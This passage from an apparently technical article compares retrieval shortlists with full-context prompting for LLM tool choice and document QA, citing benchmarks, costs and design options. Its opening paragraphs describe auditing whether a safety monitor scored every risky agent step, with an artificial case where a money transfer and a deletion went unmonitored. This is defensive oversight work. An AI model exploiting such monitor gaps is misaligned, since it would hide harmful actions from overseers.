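A companion check tests whether a monitor scored every step in which an agent used a risky tool. In one artificial example, the monitor scored only one of three such steps, missing a money transfer and a deletion, so the run failed the check. In a service that filters steps before monitoring, this check could list the risky actions that never reached the monitor, but it would not show which were harmful.

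The proposal is at an early stage. Solozobov chose the required evidence without testing whether other auditors would agree, and two of the twelve items don't come from the agent's record. The software checks whether a monitor is named but doesn't yet check what the monitor was shown. A high score means someone could examine the decision, but the monitor may still have been wrong.

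## Showing the model everything instead

A system can avoid losing items in the first stage by skipping that stage and giving the model the whole catalogue or record, an approach called *full context*. Many current models have room for it. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a limit of 1.05 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, while *War and Peace* has about 753,000 tokens.

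With full context, *R* is 1 because the right item always reaches the model. But the model then has to find that item among everything else, so *a* may fall, and the system has to process far more text.

### The break-even point

Let *a*_full be the share of requests for which the model chooses correctly from the whole catalogue. Full context does better than a candidate set when

*a*_full > R·a + (1 − R)·b

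Suppose a shortlist includes the right tool for 90% of requests, and the model picks that tool 95% of the time when it is there. With *b* = 0, the model succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of requests. Showing it the whole list does better only if it then picks correctly more than 85.5% of the time, a threshold 9.5 points below its accuracy when the shortlist includes the right tool. For a question-answering system with *b* = 0.2, the threshold rises to 87.5%.

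The threshold depends mostly on the retriever's recall. If recall is 99%, full context would need to exceed 94%, but if recall is 46%, as in the earlier model of ten places for 2,000 tools, it would need to exceed only 44%.

Two systems with similar success totals can fail on different requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the shortlist succeeds on 855, all among the 900 for which it included the right tool. If full context succeeds on 90% of those 900 and half of the other 100, its total is 860, but it fails on at least 45 requests that the shortlist handled correctly. Full-context failures are easier to investigate, though, because a reviewer can find the right tool in the prompt.

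### Retrieval and long context on documents

Researchers began testing this choice once context windows were long enough. Lee, Chen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether long-context models could take over retrieval and database queries. Other early comparisons generally found that long context was more accurate but cost much more. On LaRA, a 2025 benchmark summarised in *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), long context did better at reasoning and at comparing parts of a document, while retrieval did better at declining questions that the document doesn't answer.

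*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the model everything with retrieval on newer models. In one test, each question concerned one of 11 research papers and identified it only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. The models received either all 11 papers or the three paragraphs that best matched the question. The table shows average scores, out of 1, from an AI judge on 38 questions that the papers answer. The retrieval scores are for the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs.

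| Model | All 11 papers | Three retrieved paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 |
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 |

All five models did better with full context than with three retrieved paragraphs. The smallest lead, with GPT-5, was only two questions, and retrieving more than three paragraphs might have narrowed the gap. Retrieval did worse partly because a paragraph cut out of a paper no longer shows who wrote it, so a search for an author's name can miss it.

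With retrieval, the models declined to answer 24% to 40% of these questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had all the papers. Declining was the right response to another 12 questions in the test, which the papers didn't answer, so the overall scores of the two methods looked about equal. This could also explain part of retrieval's advantage in LaRA, because a system that declines whenever it finds no evidence gets credit when there is none to find.

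The second test used 609 news articles and questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten retrieved passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%. On 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly with these passages and 86% with long context. Long context raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 48% to 82% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 44% to 78%.

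As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, these gaps show how much the retriever lost, not what would happen if a model read everything. The whole collection has about 1.2 million tokens, too many for most models' prompts, so the researchers instead gave the long-context models every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others. This in effect set *R* to 1 by hand.

They also measured how much text a retriever would have to return to avoid missing any needed line. In one example, the question was which character cannot eat brandade, and the text said that a man named Stuart was vegan. Brandade contains fish, but a search for the dish is unlikely to rank a sentence about vegans highly. For texts of a million characters, the retriever had to return up to 217,000 characters to include every needed line.

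### How accuracy changes with length

Older models had trouble with long inputs even when everything fitted. "Lost in the Middle" (2024) found that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of the input than near the start or end. A 2025 study of 18 leading models called the decline in accuracy with longer inputs *context rot*. In Roig's tests on business documents, the best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens but did much worse with 128,000 and 200,000.

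Models have since improved quickly. In a common test, MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model must repeat its reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% in that range and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. On inputs half as long, Astra scored 100%.

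Astra's 96.3% is well above the 85.5% threshold in the example, but repeating a reply is easier than judging which of 2,000 tools suits a vague request. Scores fall more when a task uses information from all over the input. In GraphWalks, the model has to follow links through a network that fills the prompt. Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the harder version with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

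Difficulty matters at shorter lengths too. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well with 128,000 tokens, but scores collapsed as the task got harder. In *LEAPS* (2026), Opus 4.8's score fell steeply between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens on one group of tasks and only slightly on another.

Extra text can also change how a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave four models hard math problems along with unrelated material. Their scores dropped by 9% to 15%, and they wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems.

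### Is length the problem, or similar text?

A language model uses a mechanism called *attention* to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. It gives every earlier token a score, and the weights add up to 1. If the needed evidence has score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*_j, the evidence gets a weight of

e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j))

Suppose the evidence scores 12 and 32,000 irrelevant tokens score 0. The evidence still gets 84% of the weight, because e¹² is about 163,000. Adding four other tokens that also score 12 cuts its share to 19%. In theory, a few tokens that score close to the evidence can reduce its weight more than thousands of unrelated tokens do.

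Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text, and ended with a question about the code. On the model tested at the greatest length, accuracy stayed at 96% or higher even with 32,000 tokens of unrelated text. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form as the one containing the code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

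That fall is weaker evidence about the effect of distractors than it seems, because some of the added sentences gave the river a different code (about 50 of them on average in the longest prompts). Nothing indicated which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens that happened to contain no conflicting code, accuracy was 97% to 100% despite the similar sentences.

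The experiment shows that irrelevant text can be nearly harmless for a simple lookup. It also shows that giving the model the whole catalogue can't resolve a contradiction in it. If the prompt contains both this year's travel policy and last year's, without dates, the model has no basis for choosing between them.

### Whole tool catalogues in one prompt

Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) measured *a*_full for tools directly in *LongFuncEval*. They took 858 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and added randomly chosen tools to each, so that prompts ranged from 49 tools (8,000 tokens) to 741 tools (120,000 tokens). They also varied the right tool's position in the list. The model had to choose the right tool and fill in its inputs correctly. The table shows results for the simplest set of requests.

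| Model | Best score at any size | Score with 741 tools, worst to best position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 74% to 83% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% to 71% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 14% to 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 19% to 32% |

If GPT-4o kept its 94% accuracy with a shortlist, a retriever would need a recall of only 79% to 88% to match the full list, depending on where the right tool appeared in that list. For the other models, even a much weaker retriever would beat the full list. Besides choosing the wrong tool, some models made more formatting mistakes as the prompt grew, and Mistral Large invented function names.

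Random tools are easy to rule out, so a real catalogue with several refund and payment tools would probably be harder. But all these models are old, and the long-context scores above suggest that current models would lose much less accuracy.

Anthropic's tool search results support the same conclusion. The gain from searching shrank from 25 points with Opus 4 to 8.6 points with Opus 4.5, which reached 88.1% with search. If every task required Claude to search for at least one tool, Opus 4.5's searches must have found the tools it needed in at least 88.1% of tasks, because success cannot exceed *R*. A model that scored above 88.1% when choosing from the full list would have done better without search.

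Two models are too few to show a trend, and these were Anthropic's internal tests of a feature it sells. Anthropic still warns against long tool lists in its current documentation but gives no scores for newer models. It is therefore uncertain whether tool search still improves the accuracy of the strongest late-2026 models.

### What the extra tokens cost

In Anthropic's example, an agent with more than 50 tools used about 77,000 tokens before starting work when it listed every tool, and about 8,700 when it used tool search. *Prompt caching* lowers the cost of resending an agent's prompt with every call. The provider stores its computations for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text.

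OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* lists cached tokens at $1 per million. The table applies these prices to Anthropic's token counts for a task with 20 calls. It leaves out the growing conversation, the extra search calls and any charge for storing the cache.

| | Every tool listed | Tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $15.40 | $1.74 |
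| With caching | $2.23 | $0.25 |

Listing everything costs about nine times as much with or without caching, but caching cuts the difference from nearly $14 to about $2. If full context raised the success rate by five percentage points, each additional success would cost about $40 with caching. That would be reasonable for a legal search but expensive for a question about a parcel.

Larger catalogues can raise the price of a request or exceed the context window. Anthropic estimates that 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the company with 2,000 tools would need 400,000 to 800,000 to list them all. That would fit in Astra's context window, but AI2SQL reports higher rates for requests above about 272,000 tokens. If the tools were as long as the 58 that took up 55,000 tokens, all 2,000 would need about 1.9 million and would not fit.

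Caching works only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. A fixed catalogue meets this condition, but a shortlist placed at the start of the prompt changes with every request. Anthropic's tool search avoids the problem by adding tools after the part of the conversation that the provider has stored. A safety monitor benefits less from caching because only its instructions stay the same from one conversation to the next.

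Even with a stored prompt, a long input makes each new token more expensive to produce, because the model computes it from all the tokens before it. On rented hardware, Belcak and colleagues found that serving a model with a context window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 cost 3.6 times as much per generated token for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers often don't notice because providers usually quote a single price per token.

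### Filters inside the model

Putting an item in the prompt does not guarantee that the model can use it. Some models save computation with *sparse attention*, in which each new token draws on only some of the earlier ones. If a model selects 2,000 of 500,000 tokens at each step, the selection works like a retriever with *k* = 2,000, and a poor one can leave out the refund tool.

A simpler version is a *sliding window*, which covers only the most recent tokens. Gemma 4 31B has some layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and others that cover the whole input. Step 3.7 Flash uses windows of 512 tokens in three out of every four layers. Distant text can still affect the answer through the remaining layers, but fewer layers can use it directly.

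The server that runs the model can also discard information. As the model reads, the server stores data about each token in a *key-value cache* so that the model doesn't have to process the token again. The cache grows with the length of the input. Salle and colleagues mention several methods for shrinking it, including one that keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. Suppose a customer asks several questions about shipping before asking about a refund. The refund tool's description may have received little attention by then, so the server may already have discarded it. Methods that select tokens again for each new question avoid this mistake, but they have to keep the data somewhere.

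Such a loss would be even harder to notice than an incomplete shortlist. The log would show the full catalogue in the prompt, and a reviewer would conclude that the model had the refund tool and ignored it.

One of Liu's experiments suggests that skipping even irrelevant tokens can reduce accuracy. Liu hid the unrelated text from the model's attention but left the remaining words at their original positions, thousands of places apart. With 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from at least 96% to about 50%, although the model could still attend to the sentence with the code. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and its training probably never included such gaps. Models trained with sparse attention should handle them better, so the result is mainly a warning against adding this kind of filter to a model trained without it.

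### Always listing some items

Builders can also combine the two approaches, most simply by keeping a few items permanently in the prompt and searching for the rest. Anthropic recommends keeping an agent's three to five most-used tools loaded. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has a setting that keeps all the tools from a chosen server loaded.

If the permanent tools handle a share *p* of requests and the search has a recall of *R*_s on the others, then

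R = p + (1 − p)·R_s

With *p* = 0.4 and *R*_s = 0.85, overall recall is 91%. The gain is largest for tools that are used often but hard to find by search. However, frequency is a poor guide for emergency tools. An assistant may need its tool for stopping a mistaken payment only once a year, but missing it then could be expensive, so it may be worth always showing the model that tool too.

### Names first, details on demand

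Tool descriptions take up much more space than names. If a name takes ten tokens, all 2,000 names fit in 20,000 tokens. The agent can then read the whole list and request the full description of any tool that looks useful.

Copilot CLI does something similar. With fewer than about 30 tools, it loads them all. With more, the agent can see that the other tools exist and roughly what they are for, and it searches for the full definitions when it needs them. Anthropic's software also gives the agent a summary of the available tools. Tools loaded by a search stay available until compaction removes them, after which the agent has to search again.

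Unlike a shortlist, a list of names shows the agent what else exists, but it works only if the names are informative. An agent could easily find a tool called "get_refund_completion_date" but might overlook the same tool if it were called "fin_audit_lookup_2". In effect, the strong model does the first stage of filtering itself, based on the names.

### Splitting the catalogue across several calls

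A system can also show the model everything in parts. It could divide the 2,000 tools into 40 batches of 50, ask the model to pick at most one tool from each, and then have it choose among the picks. If the model picks the right tool from its batch 97% of the time, and then chooses it from among the picks 90% of the time, the system succeeds on 87% of requests, slightly more than the 85.5% in the example.

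The system still has to process every description, but each prompt is short and the calls can run at the same time. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) offers some support for splitting by number of items instead of by length. In its experiments, models handled many small tasks at once, and adding irrelevant sentences raised the average length of each task from 136 to 326 tokens. Performance barely changed, so length alone probably didn't cause the decline that came with more tasks.

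For a request that needs one tool, 39 of the 40 batches contain nothing useful, and the model should pick nothing from them. If it wrongly picks a tool from 30% of those batches, about 12 plausible but wrong tools reach the final round. This design depends heavily on the model's ability to pick nothing when no tool fits.

Splitting can also lose information that no single part contains. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model trained to manage long inputs. It matched GPT-5.4 on one benchmark once documents exceeded 40,000 tokens, but it did worse on longer documents when it had to find their most common words, because its way of combining results lost information. Similarly, a model that kept only the ten most common words from each part of a document would miss a word that ranked eleventh in every part, even though that word might be among the most common overall.

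### Letting the model search the input itself

A *recursive language model* goes further and lets the model decide how to divide the input. As Salle and colleagues describe it, the software stores the input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the prompt. For the refund request, the process might work like this:

1. The model writes code to count the tools in the catalogue and print a few examples.
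2. It searches the descriptions for "refund" and related words.
3. It splits the remaining tools into groups and calls a copy of itself to examine each group.
4. It compares the results and reads the full descriptions of the best candidates.

Salle and colleagues report that in earlier question-answering tests, a recursive model built on GPT-5 did better than an agent that relied on compaction. The recursive model can return to a passage it first treated as unimportant because its stored input stays complete, unlike a summary.

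Belcak and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, in which the agent reads selected parts of a long input from a file. They shortened the agent's history often enough to keep the context small, typically between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy across a broad set of tasks with long inputs or many steps. OpenAI has adopted a similar idea for long coding sessions, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows to recover a requirement that the notes omit.

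These designs still have a first stage, because the model's code selects which passages the model reads. A search for "refund" will miss a description that uses "reimbursement" instead. Unlike a fixed retriever, the model can try another word or write a loop that covers every item, but only if it detects that its first search was incomplete.
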